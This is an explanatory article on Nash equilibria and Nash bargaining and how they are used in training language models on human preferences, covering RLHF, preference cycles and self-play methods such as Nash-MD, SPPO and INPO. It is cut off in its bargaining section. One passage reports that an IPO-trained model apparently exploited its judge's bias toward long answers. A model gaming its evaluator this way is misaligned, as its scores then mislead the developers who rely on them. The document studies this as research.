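# Nash Equilibrium Preference Learning and Nash Bargaining: How They Differ

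## Two ideas named after John Nash

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others decide. Two of its central ideas are named after the American mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one agreement between parties who can all gain by agreeing. Researchers who train language models now use both ideas.

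In preference learning, an equilibrium is a policy that no rival can beat. A policy is the rule, here a language model, that assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt. A bargaining solution is the agreement that a given set of parties should settle on. A party can be a person, a group or a training objective, so long as its interest counts separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) names its method after the equilibrium. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also trains on human preferences but uses the bargaining solution. A reader cannot tell from the word "Nash" alone what a method computes or what data it needs.

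### Agreements with and without an umpire

Nash published both ideas within four months. He defined the equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (January 1950) and proved, in about a page, that every finite game has one. *The Bargaining Problem* followed in April. He returned to the equilibrium at greater length in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

The two theories start from opposite assumptions about agreements. In Nash's non-cooperative games, each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating. In cooperative games, the players may talk and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. Holt and Roth (2004) emphasize enforcement in *The Nash equilibrium*. Many deals are possible when a court can enforce them, but without enforcement the only deals that last are equilibria, which each side wants to keep as long as the others do. Nash thought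 a negotiation could be modeled as moves in a larger non-cooperative game, and he took this approach to bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

A small game in the 1951 paper shows how much the umpire matters. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player: α | Second player: β |
|---|---|---|
| First player: a | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| First player: b | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

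The first player does better with b whatever the second does, getting 10 instead of 1 against α and −1 instead of −10 against β. The second player has the same reason to choose β. The only equilibrium is therefore b and β, where each gets −1, although each would get 1 if they played a and α. Promising to play a and α doesn't help unless an umpire enforces the promise, because either player gains 9 by breaking it. Game theorists now call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

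### Equilibrium and the minimax theorem

A strategy is a plan for playing the game. A pure strategy specifies a definite action, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several. A payoff is a number that measures a player's result, and when players mix, they care about its average. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy earns the highest payoff available against the others. Nash's 1951 existence proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any action that would give a higher payoff than the player's current strategy. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some combination of strategies unchanged. That combination is an equilibrium, because the rule would change it if any player had a better action to shift to.

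The games used in preference learning are constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so one player gains only what the other loses. If that number is 0, the game is called zero-sum. In a simple constant-sum game, two players each show heads or tails on a coin. The first wins if the coins match, the second wins if they differ, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch.

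Now let the first player show heads with probability *p*. Against an opponent who always shows heads, she wins with probability *p*; against one who always shows tails, with probability 1 − *p*. Her worst case is the smaller of the two numbers, and she makes it as large as possible by setting *p* to one half. That guarantees her an average payoff of 1/2. The second player can hold her to exactly 1/2 by mixing evenly as well. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the two numbers coincide in every finite two-player game of this type. If $U(p,q)$ is the first player's average payoff when the players use mixed strategies *p* and *q*, the minimax theorem is

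$$\max_p \min_q U(p,q) = \min_q \max_p U(p,q).$$

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least the second player can hold her to. A player who has found the right mixture of strategies could announce it in advance without being worse off.

Nash pointed out that for two-person zero-sum games this theorem and the existence of an equilibrium are equivalent, and that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same payoffs. In other games, the payoffs can differ between equilibria. The 1951 paper has an example in which one equilibrium pays the players 1 and 2 and another pays them 2 and 1, and the definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them. So "no rival can beat it" is a fair description of an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric constant-sum game, where both sides have the same options and the strategy wins at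 least half the time against anyone, but not of equilibria in general, as the example where both players get −1 shows.

### The bargaining problem

Nash considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He idealised them as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities the parties can reach together. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, and the differences between a party's utilities are meaningful. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. Since the parties may also agree to toss a coin between two outcomes, Nash took the feasible set to be convex, meaning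 that any point on the line between two feasible points is also feasible.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. There are usually many such outcomes, and they share out the gains very differently. From four conditions on a fair bargain Nash derived a rule that selects one of them. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither party below the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest value of

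$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' utilities and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their utilities at the disagreement point. This quantity is the Nash product.

Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree how to split it, and each values money in proportion to the amount. If the talks fail, the first gets nothing and the second gets £20 from elsewhere. If the first receives £*x* in a deal, their gains are *x* and 80 − *x*. The product of these gains is 1,200 at *x* = 20, 1,500 at 30, 1,600 at 40 and 1,500 at 50. It is largest at 40, so the solution gives the first person £40 and the second £60, a gain of £40 each. If neither had anything to fall back on, they would split the money evenly. Maximising the total would not determine the split, because every split adds up to £100.

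Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists what each object is worth to each of them, so the gains from any trade can be calculated. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box in return for the pen, the toy and the knife.

| Trade | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
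| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Same, but Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Same, but Bill adds the box | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Same, but Jack adds the hat | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Bill gives only the book | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these trades have a higher total than the solution, 18 against 17, and one of them leaves Jack with no gain. But the totals mean little here, because the scale of each man's utility is arbitrary. If all of Jack's numbers were multiplied by ten, every product in the last column would grow tenfold, so the same trade would still have the highest product. But the trade in which Bill adds the box would have the highest total.

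Nash limited his bargaining theory to situations in which both people could gain. This excludes constant-sum games, because one player's gain is the other's loss and every outcome is already Pareto efficient. Two policies that compete for the same votes therefore have nothing to bargain over. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain from an agreement. If their disagreement point is −1 each, agreeing on a and α gains each of them 2, and the product of their gains is 4, the largest they can reach.

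### Standard training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to steer a language model by human judgements. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response *y* a single score *r*(*y*). The customary link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model,

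$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers response *y* to response *y′*. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, a lead of 0.69 means that two thirds of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 means that 88% do. Fitting the model amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

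In the second stage the developers adjust the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, the starting model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for a single prompt, which is to multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response's reward is 0.69 higher than another's, its odds against the other double when β is 1 and rise about a thousandfold when β is 0.1. When β is small enough, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring response.

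### Preference cycles

Giving each response one score puts all the responses in a single order, but a population's preferences may not have one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of the population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

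Under Bradley–Terry, each of those majorities requires a score lead of 0.69. The three leads, A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The majorities require a total of 2.08, so no scores fit. A more flexible formula would not solve this. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses ties, scores that respect every majority exist exactly when the preferences contain no cycle.

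The developers can still fit a reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer the response to a randomly drawn alternative. In the even three-way cycle, each response has a Borda score of one half, so the rewards are equal and RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. A slight imbalance can change RLHF's output completely, as Munos and colleagues show with a similar cycle among three groups. If the first group makes up slightly less than a third of the population, RLHF without a penalty always produces one response; if slightly more, it always produces a different one. The equilibrium gives each response close to a third of the probability in both cases and changes smoothly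 as the group's share changes.

It is harder to say how often cycles occur in practice. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses led to a cycle. They also prove that as the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast. This result assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the others. The theorem also counts cycles among bad responses, which a developer may not care about. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies that observed cycles in human preference data.

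Munos and colleagues replaced the single score with a preference model that takes both responses together and estimates $P(y \succ y')$ directly, so it can represent a cycle as easily as a ranking. They had other reasons too, including that a reward model's scores depend on which responses the developers happened to compare. A pairwise model largely avoids this dependence.

Without scores, however, there is no longer a reward to maximise. The replacement is a preference game: two policies each produce a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that its response is the preferred one. The payoffs add up to 1, so von Neumann's theorem applies, and the goal becomes a policy π that does as well as possible against its worst opponent π′:

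$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For the even cycle, this game is rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium policy picks A, B and C with probability one third each and wins half the time against any opponent.

The three two-thirds majorities are enough to define this game. To set up a bargaining problem between the three groups, one would also have to know how much better the first group finds A than B, how bad it finds C, and what each group would get if they failed to agree.

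## Training a model on a preference game

To train a model on a preference game, developers first fit a model of pairwise preferences and define the game. They then decide whether to penalise drift from the starting model, and search for the game's equilibrium. This search is the hard part, and most of the methods below differ mainly in how they do it.

### The preference model

Munos and colleagues built their preference model out of a language model. They prompted it to act as an expert rater, showed it a text with two summaries, and converted one of its output numbers into a probability. They then trained it on 92,820 human comparisons by minimising the average of

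$$-\log P(y_w \succ y_l),$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result is the share of people who prefer one response to the other. The trained model agreed with about 78% of human choices in a test set, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. That is a small gain, so the case for pairwise models rests more on cycles than on accuracy.

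The theory also assumes that $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to 1. A network that takes the two responses in order may violate this slightly, but a developer can enforce it by averaging over both orders.

Many later studies use an existing judge instead of collecting new human comparisons. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses PairRM, a small model that outputs a relative score for each pair of responses. These scores need not fit any single ranking, so PairRM can represent cycles. The equilibrium in such a study is defined by the judge's preferences, including any biases, such as one towards long answers.

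### Why one model can play both sides

Any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, and this fixes the value of the game, the payoff each side gets when both choose well. Whatever policy the first player picks, the second can copy it and hold her to 1/2, so

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first player can also copy the second, so the second player cannot keep her win probability below 1/2. By von Neumann's theorem, the highest win probability she can guarantee equals the lowest the second player can limit her to, so both are 1/2. A policy π\* that attains this maximum wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use π\*, neither can gain by switching, so one policy is enough to describe the equilibrium.

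In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that two copies of a policy that start identical and follow the same update rule stay identical throughout training. Developers can therefore train one model against itself (self-play), which takes less memory and is more stable than training two separate models against each other. Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium a Minimax Winner, Wu and colleagues call it a von Neumann winner, and social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, because no other lottery over responses beats it on average.

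### Adding a penalty

As in RLHF, developers can add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy μ. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. The preference model is more accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and the developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. In the regularised game each player pays for their own drift:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

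Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The payoffs still add up to 1, so the value is still 1/2 and one policy still serves for both players. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the original game can have many. The equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)/\tau},$$

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself.

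The penalty also moves the equilibrium. For example, in the even cycle from the previous section, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Highest win rate an opponent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9% | 11% | 61.8% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% | 59.4% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% | 50.8% |
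| none | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

With τ at 1, the trained policy is almost the same as the reference policy, and an opponent that always answers C beats it nearly 62% of the time. The trained policy is still the equilibrium of the regularised game, because the opponent's penalty for departing from the reference policy outweighs the votes it gains. Readers therefore need to know the game and the value of τ to interpret a claim that a method "converges to the Nash equilibrium".

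### Cycling between policies

The simplest way to search for an equilibrium, replacing the policy in every round with the best reply to it, fails on the even cycle. The best reply to always answering A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Each new policy beats the previous one two thirds of the time, so a developer who only compared each version with the last would see an improvement every time, even though training returns to its starting policy after three rounds.

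Smaller steps do not cure this by themselves. The standard small-step rule, called multiplicative weights, is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

where η is the learning rate and $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of response *y* against the current policy. Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20%. Their win rates against it are 52%, 45% and 53%. With η at 1, the new shares are 50.8%, 28.5% and 20.7%. A was already too common, yet its share has grown, because A beats B and there is still more B than C. Later C catches up and overtakes A, and then B overtakes C.

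Some algebra shows that the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium of this game. Let $Z_t$ be the number that rescales the probabilities in round *t*. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) + \log Z_t - \tfrac{\eta}{2}.$$

The average win rate of the policy's responses against the policy is exactly 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z_t$ is therefore at least η/2, and it is larger whenever the responses' win rates differ. Unless the policy starts at equilibrium, the distance keeps growing and the policy never reaches equilibrium.

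The average of all the policies does approach the equilibrium, which is called average-iterate convergence. In last-iterate convergence, the most recent policy approaches it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the difference matters for language models because using the average policy would require a developer to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the models' parameters would take less storage, but the resulting model does not give answers the same probabilities as the average policy.

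Swamy and colleagues saw this behaviour in a neural network when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on preferences over where it ended up. Any end point lost to those slightly further round the circle, and between two end points in the same direction, the one further out won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the robot's end points evenly over all directions. During training the robot kept sweeping around the circle, so it matched the equilibrium only on average.

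The usual measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium is the duality gap. In the game without a penalty it is

$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = 2\max_y P(y \succ \pi) - 1.$$

The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. A policy that always answers A has a gap of 1/3 in the even cycle. Computing the gap requires the strongest possible rival policy, which nobody can find for a real language model. Published studies mostly report win rates against a few chosen rivals instead, but a policy can do well against all of them and still be easily beaten by another policy.

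### Nash-MD and the summarisation experiment

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, stops the cycling by pulling the policy towards the reference policy in every round. The MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy while limiting how far it moves in one step. Each round begins with a mixture of the current and reference policies,

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

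The algorithm then raises the probability of the responses that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)}.$$

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against the current policy. Changing the opponent lets Munos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau,\pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

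The pull towards the reference policy shrinks the distance by a constant fraction, and the last term bounds the error that each step can add. If the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule, the distance after *T* rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The last iterate therefore converges, but only to the equilibrium of the regularised game.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so the practical version samples from an approximate mixture one token at a time and takes ordinary gradient steps. It also makes the reference policy's weight in the mixture a separate setting. With a weight of 0 the method is plain self-play, and with a weight of 1 the model trains only against the fixed reference policy.

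Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. With their τ of 0.008, the theorem's bound after that many steps would still be about 12.5, which is too loose to show much about how close these policies came to the equilibrium. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 samples for each pair of policies, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

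| Policy | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF | Wins against Nash-MD (0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 50% | 40.2% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD (0.125) | 98.2% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Nash-MD (0.375) | 98.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD (0.75) | 96.5% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Trained only against starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

The number in brackets is the reference policy's weight in the mixture. The starting model is such a weak opponent that the first column of results barely separates the best policies. RLHF has the highest score there, yet it loses to Nash-MD (0.125) about 60% of the time. The policy trained only against the starting model beats it 94% of the time. That score would look excellent on its own, but Nash-MD (0.125) beats this policy 84% of the time.

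That policy scored 93.3% against the starting model, the opponent it trained against, while self-play scored 98.1%. Both scores come from the preference model used in training and include the penalty. The policy's training had therefore failed to find a true best reply, so the choice of opponent can't fully explain the policy's weakness.

Nash-MD (0.125) beat all 13 other policies in the experiment, but nobody searched for a new policy that might beat it. The comparison with RLHF also does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because RLHF used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully and presented the experiment as a demonstration that the approach can work, not as a ranking of methods.

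### SPPO: from multiplicative weights to a squared loss

The method of Wu and colleagues, SPPO, starts from multiplicative weights without a penalty. Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t.$$

This is a target for each response separately, so a developer can train the new model to match it by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. The obstacle is $Z_t$, which is a sum over all possible responses. Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with η/2. As the distance formula above shows, η/2 is the smallest value it can take, and the two are close when η is small or the responses have similar win rates. The loss becomes

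$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat P$ is an estimate of the win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, one that wins more should become more likely, and one that wins less should become less likely.

In the experiments a round went as follows.

1. The current model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
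2. PairRM compared the five with one another, which gave each response an estimated win rate.
3. The developers kept the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores.
4. They trained the model on the squared loss, and the result became the model for the next round.

The usual alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall even if the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops more. SPPO avoids this by setting a target for each response.

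Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches equilibrium, with a duality gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The experiments differ greatly from the setting of the theorem, which requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. They used a learning rate η of 1,000, ran for three rounds, and evaluated the latest model instead of the average.

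The benchmark results from 2024 were nevertheless good for models of that size. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 prompts, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Mistral-7B rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% over the three rounds of SPPO. Repeated DPO in the same set-up reached 24.2% in the second round and fell to 22.3% in the third, though a public model trained with repeated DPO scored 26.4%. Llama-3-8B rose from 22.9% to 38.8% with SPPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, Mistral-7B rose from 12.6 to 23.3. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades each answer individually out of ten, barely changed, from 7.51 to 7.59.

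How strong a model appears can depend heavily on the judge. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with IPO, a related method that fits the gap between two responses. When PairRM, the judge that defined the game, compared the two directly, the third-round IPO model beat the third-round SPPO model. But the IPO model scored only 20.1% on AlpacaEval, and its answers were about a quarter longer than SPPO's. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's preference for longer answers.

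### SPO, DNO and INPO

SPPO is easy to confuse with SPO, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues. Both names stand for "Self-Play Preference Optimization", and both methods are designed to find the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. Wu and colleagues write that they developed SPPO independently and added the extra P to tell the two apart. SPO gives each response a reward equal to its win rate against other recent responses and passes these rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its experiments use simulated robots and problems with three options, not language models. On the three-option problems, where the equilibrium is easy to calculate, SPO found it almost exactly.

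*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) removes $Z_t$ differently, by training on pairs of responses and fitting the difference between their win rates, so that $Z_t$ cancels out. Its convergence theorem covers only the average policy. Rosset and colleagues add that, if each round's training is accurate enough, the new policy beats the one before it. But the greedy policies in the even cycle also beat their predecessors every time, so this guarantee doesn't rule out cycling.

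The version the developers ran is close to repeated DPO. GPT-4 ranked the responses and also supplied some of them, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the game, since the model also learned from the rankings and responses of a much stronger model.

The win rates are costly to estimate, because each response needs several comparisons. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, needs only one choice per pair. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, define

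$$h_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\mu(y_w)}{\mu(y_l)} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}.$$

INPO minimises the average of $(h_t - \eta/2)^2$. The target $\eta/2$ is the same for every pair, however close the vote. This works because $h_t$ is the difference between two terms, one for each response. If both responses come from the current policy, averaging over many random pairs replaces the single votes with each response's win rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the same policy as fitting the win rates directly. They also prove last-iterate convergence to the regularised equilibrium, provided the policy's probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the reference policy's.

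They compared the methods from the same starting model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Repeated DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Repeated DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

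Switching INPO from a reward model to a preference model added five points on AlpacaEval, which fits the argument for pairwise preferences. But INPO already had most of its lead over repeated DPO when it used a reward model, whose scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. The better results may therefore come more from how INPO trains than from its ability to handle cycles.

### Reaching the original equilibrium

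Nash-MD and INPO converge in the last iterate, but the penalty makes the equilibrium they reach differ from that of the original game. The theorems for SPPO, SPO and DNO apply to the original game, but cover only the average policy. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, is designed to converge in the last iterate to the original equilibrium. It repeatedly solves a regularised game and uses each solution as the next reference policy.

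The even cycle shows why this helps. With τ at 0.1 and a reference policy of 80%, 10% and 10%, the first solution is 63%, 7% and 30%. Using that solution as the new reference policy gives about 36%, 10% and 54%. The shares still fluctuate, but the KL distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.51 to 0.36 and then to 0.20. Wang and colleagues prove that the distance keeps falling until the policy reaches an equilibrium of the original game. In practice nobody knows when each regularised game is solved, so MPO replaces the reference policy after a fixed number of steps.

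Because the reference policy moves with the model, the penalty no longer protects a developer who added it to keep the model near a policy known to be safe. The judge may also be less reliable on responses far from those it was trained on.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety with Gemma-2B, scoring answers with a separate cost model where lower scores are safer. On one set of prompts, the average cost fell from 6.37 to −11.38 over three rounds. A run with the same number of prompts but no self-play reached only −4.18. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. It preferred the full method's answers 80% of the time, but preferred those from the run without self-play only 30% of the time and rated more than half of those pairs as ties. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on pairwise preferences can overfit to its opponent, much as RLHF can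 overfit to a reward model. General ability improved only slightly, with Llama-3-8B's average on six benchmarks rising from 33.2 to 34.0 after four rounds.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the penalty. They study optimistic multiplicative weights, which takes two steps in each round. The algorithm first makes a provisional update using the win rates from the previous round. It then measures win rates against this provisional policy and uses them to make the real update from the round's starting policy. This damps the cycling because the algorithm responds to a prediction of the opponent's next policy instead of its previous one.

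Their December 2025 theorem shows that after an initial phase, the latest policy approaches the original equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the bound on the distance shrinks by a constant factor every round. Cutting the duality gap tenfold then takes a fixed number of extra rounds, whereas SPPO's bound requires multiplying the total number of rounds by a hundred.

The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The even cycle meets this condition, but adding a gibberish response that everyone ranks last breaks it, because no equilibrium uses the gibberish. A Condorcet winner, which is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, also breaks it, because the equilibrium then always gives that response. Language models can produce a vast number of bad responses, so the assumption will almost never hold for them. The bound on the initial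 phase is also enormous, because it grows with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 1,000 responses, ε is at most 1/1,000, so this factor alone is at least 10¹⁸. Chen and colleagues think their bounds are far from tight.

Chen and colleagues simulated random games with 10 responses, or 100 when a neural network represented the policy. In the smaller games, the optimistic method converged linearly, while methods with a penalty stalled at a gap that depended on the penalty's strength. SPPO and MPO did not converge, perhaps because each round involves solving another optimisation problem, for which the simulations allowed only ten steps. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try the optimistic method on a language model.

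| Method | Which equilibrium | Which policy converges | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Latest | Needs samples from a mixture of two policies |
| SPO | Original | Average | Needs win rates against recent responses |
| SPPO | Original | Average | Needs estimated win rates for each response |
| DNO | Original | Average | Practical version is close to repeated DPO |
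| INPO | Regularised | Latest | Policy must stay within a fixed factor of the reference |
| MPO | Original | Latest | Reference policy moves during training |
| Optimistic weights | Original | Latest | Some equilibrium must use every response |

### More than two players

A model trained against one opponent at a time may learn to beat that opponent and few others. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single opponent with a group. Each of *n* policies is trained to produce responses that people prefer to those of all the others, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. When all *n* policies are the same, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Adding players does not give them an agreement to bargain over, so the game is still a competition.

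The update extends multiplicative weights. A policy starts from the geometric average of its rivals' probabilities and shifts towards the responses with the highest average win rate against them:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)})\Big).$$

Training many language models at once would take a lot of compute, so one version of MNPO uses a weighted mix of the model's own earlier versions as its opponents. Several earlier methods are special cases of this version, including DPO, where the only opponent is the reference policy, and DNO, where it is the current policy.

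The theory is weaker than in the two-player game. Von Neumann's theorem covers only two players, so a policy at a multiplayer equilibrium has no guaranteed win rate if several rivals change at once. The update also doesn't match the stated objective, because it averages separate contests between two policies instead of measuring how often one response beats a whole group. If all the rivals use the same policy, that average is the win rate against that policy. A policy that is the best reply to copies of itself under this average is therefore also an equilibrium of the two-player game. The extra players would then affect the path that training takes more than where it should end up.

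A better path could still be useful, because the models trained against one fixed opponent did so badly. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* reports better results than earlier two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks, including tests with varied annotators. Higher benchmark scores are evidence that the models improved, but they don't measure the duality gap, so some untested policy might still beat these models.

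## Bargaining between groups of people

The preference game pools a population's preferences and uses only the share of people who prefer one response to another, so it makes no difference who they are or how much they care. In bargaining, each group has its own utility function, and the developers look for one policy that gives every group a reasonable gain.

### From groups to a policy

The procedure has four steps.

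1. Name the parties and give each a weight $w_m$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Learn a utility function for each party. Party *m*'s utility from a policy, $U_m(\pi)$, is its average utility over the prompts and the policy's responses.
3. Fix the disagreement point, which gives party *m* a utility of $d_m$.
4. Among the policies that leave every party above its $d_m$, choose the one with the largest weighted Nash product:

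$$\prod_m \big(U_m(\pi) - d_m\big)^{w_m}.$$

Maximising the sum of $w_m \log(U_m(\pi) - d_m)$ gives the same policy as maximising the weighted Nash product and is usually easier to compute. A small increase in party *m*'s utility raises this sum by about the size of the increase times $w_m$, divided by the party's current gain, $U_m(\pi) - d_m$. With equal weights, the same small increase therefore counts about ten times as much for a party that has gained 1 as for a party that has gained 10.

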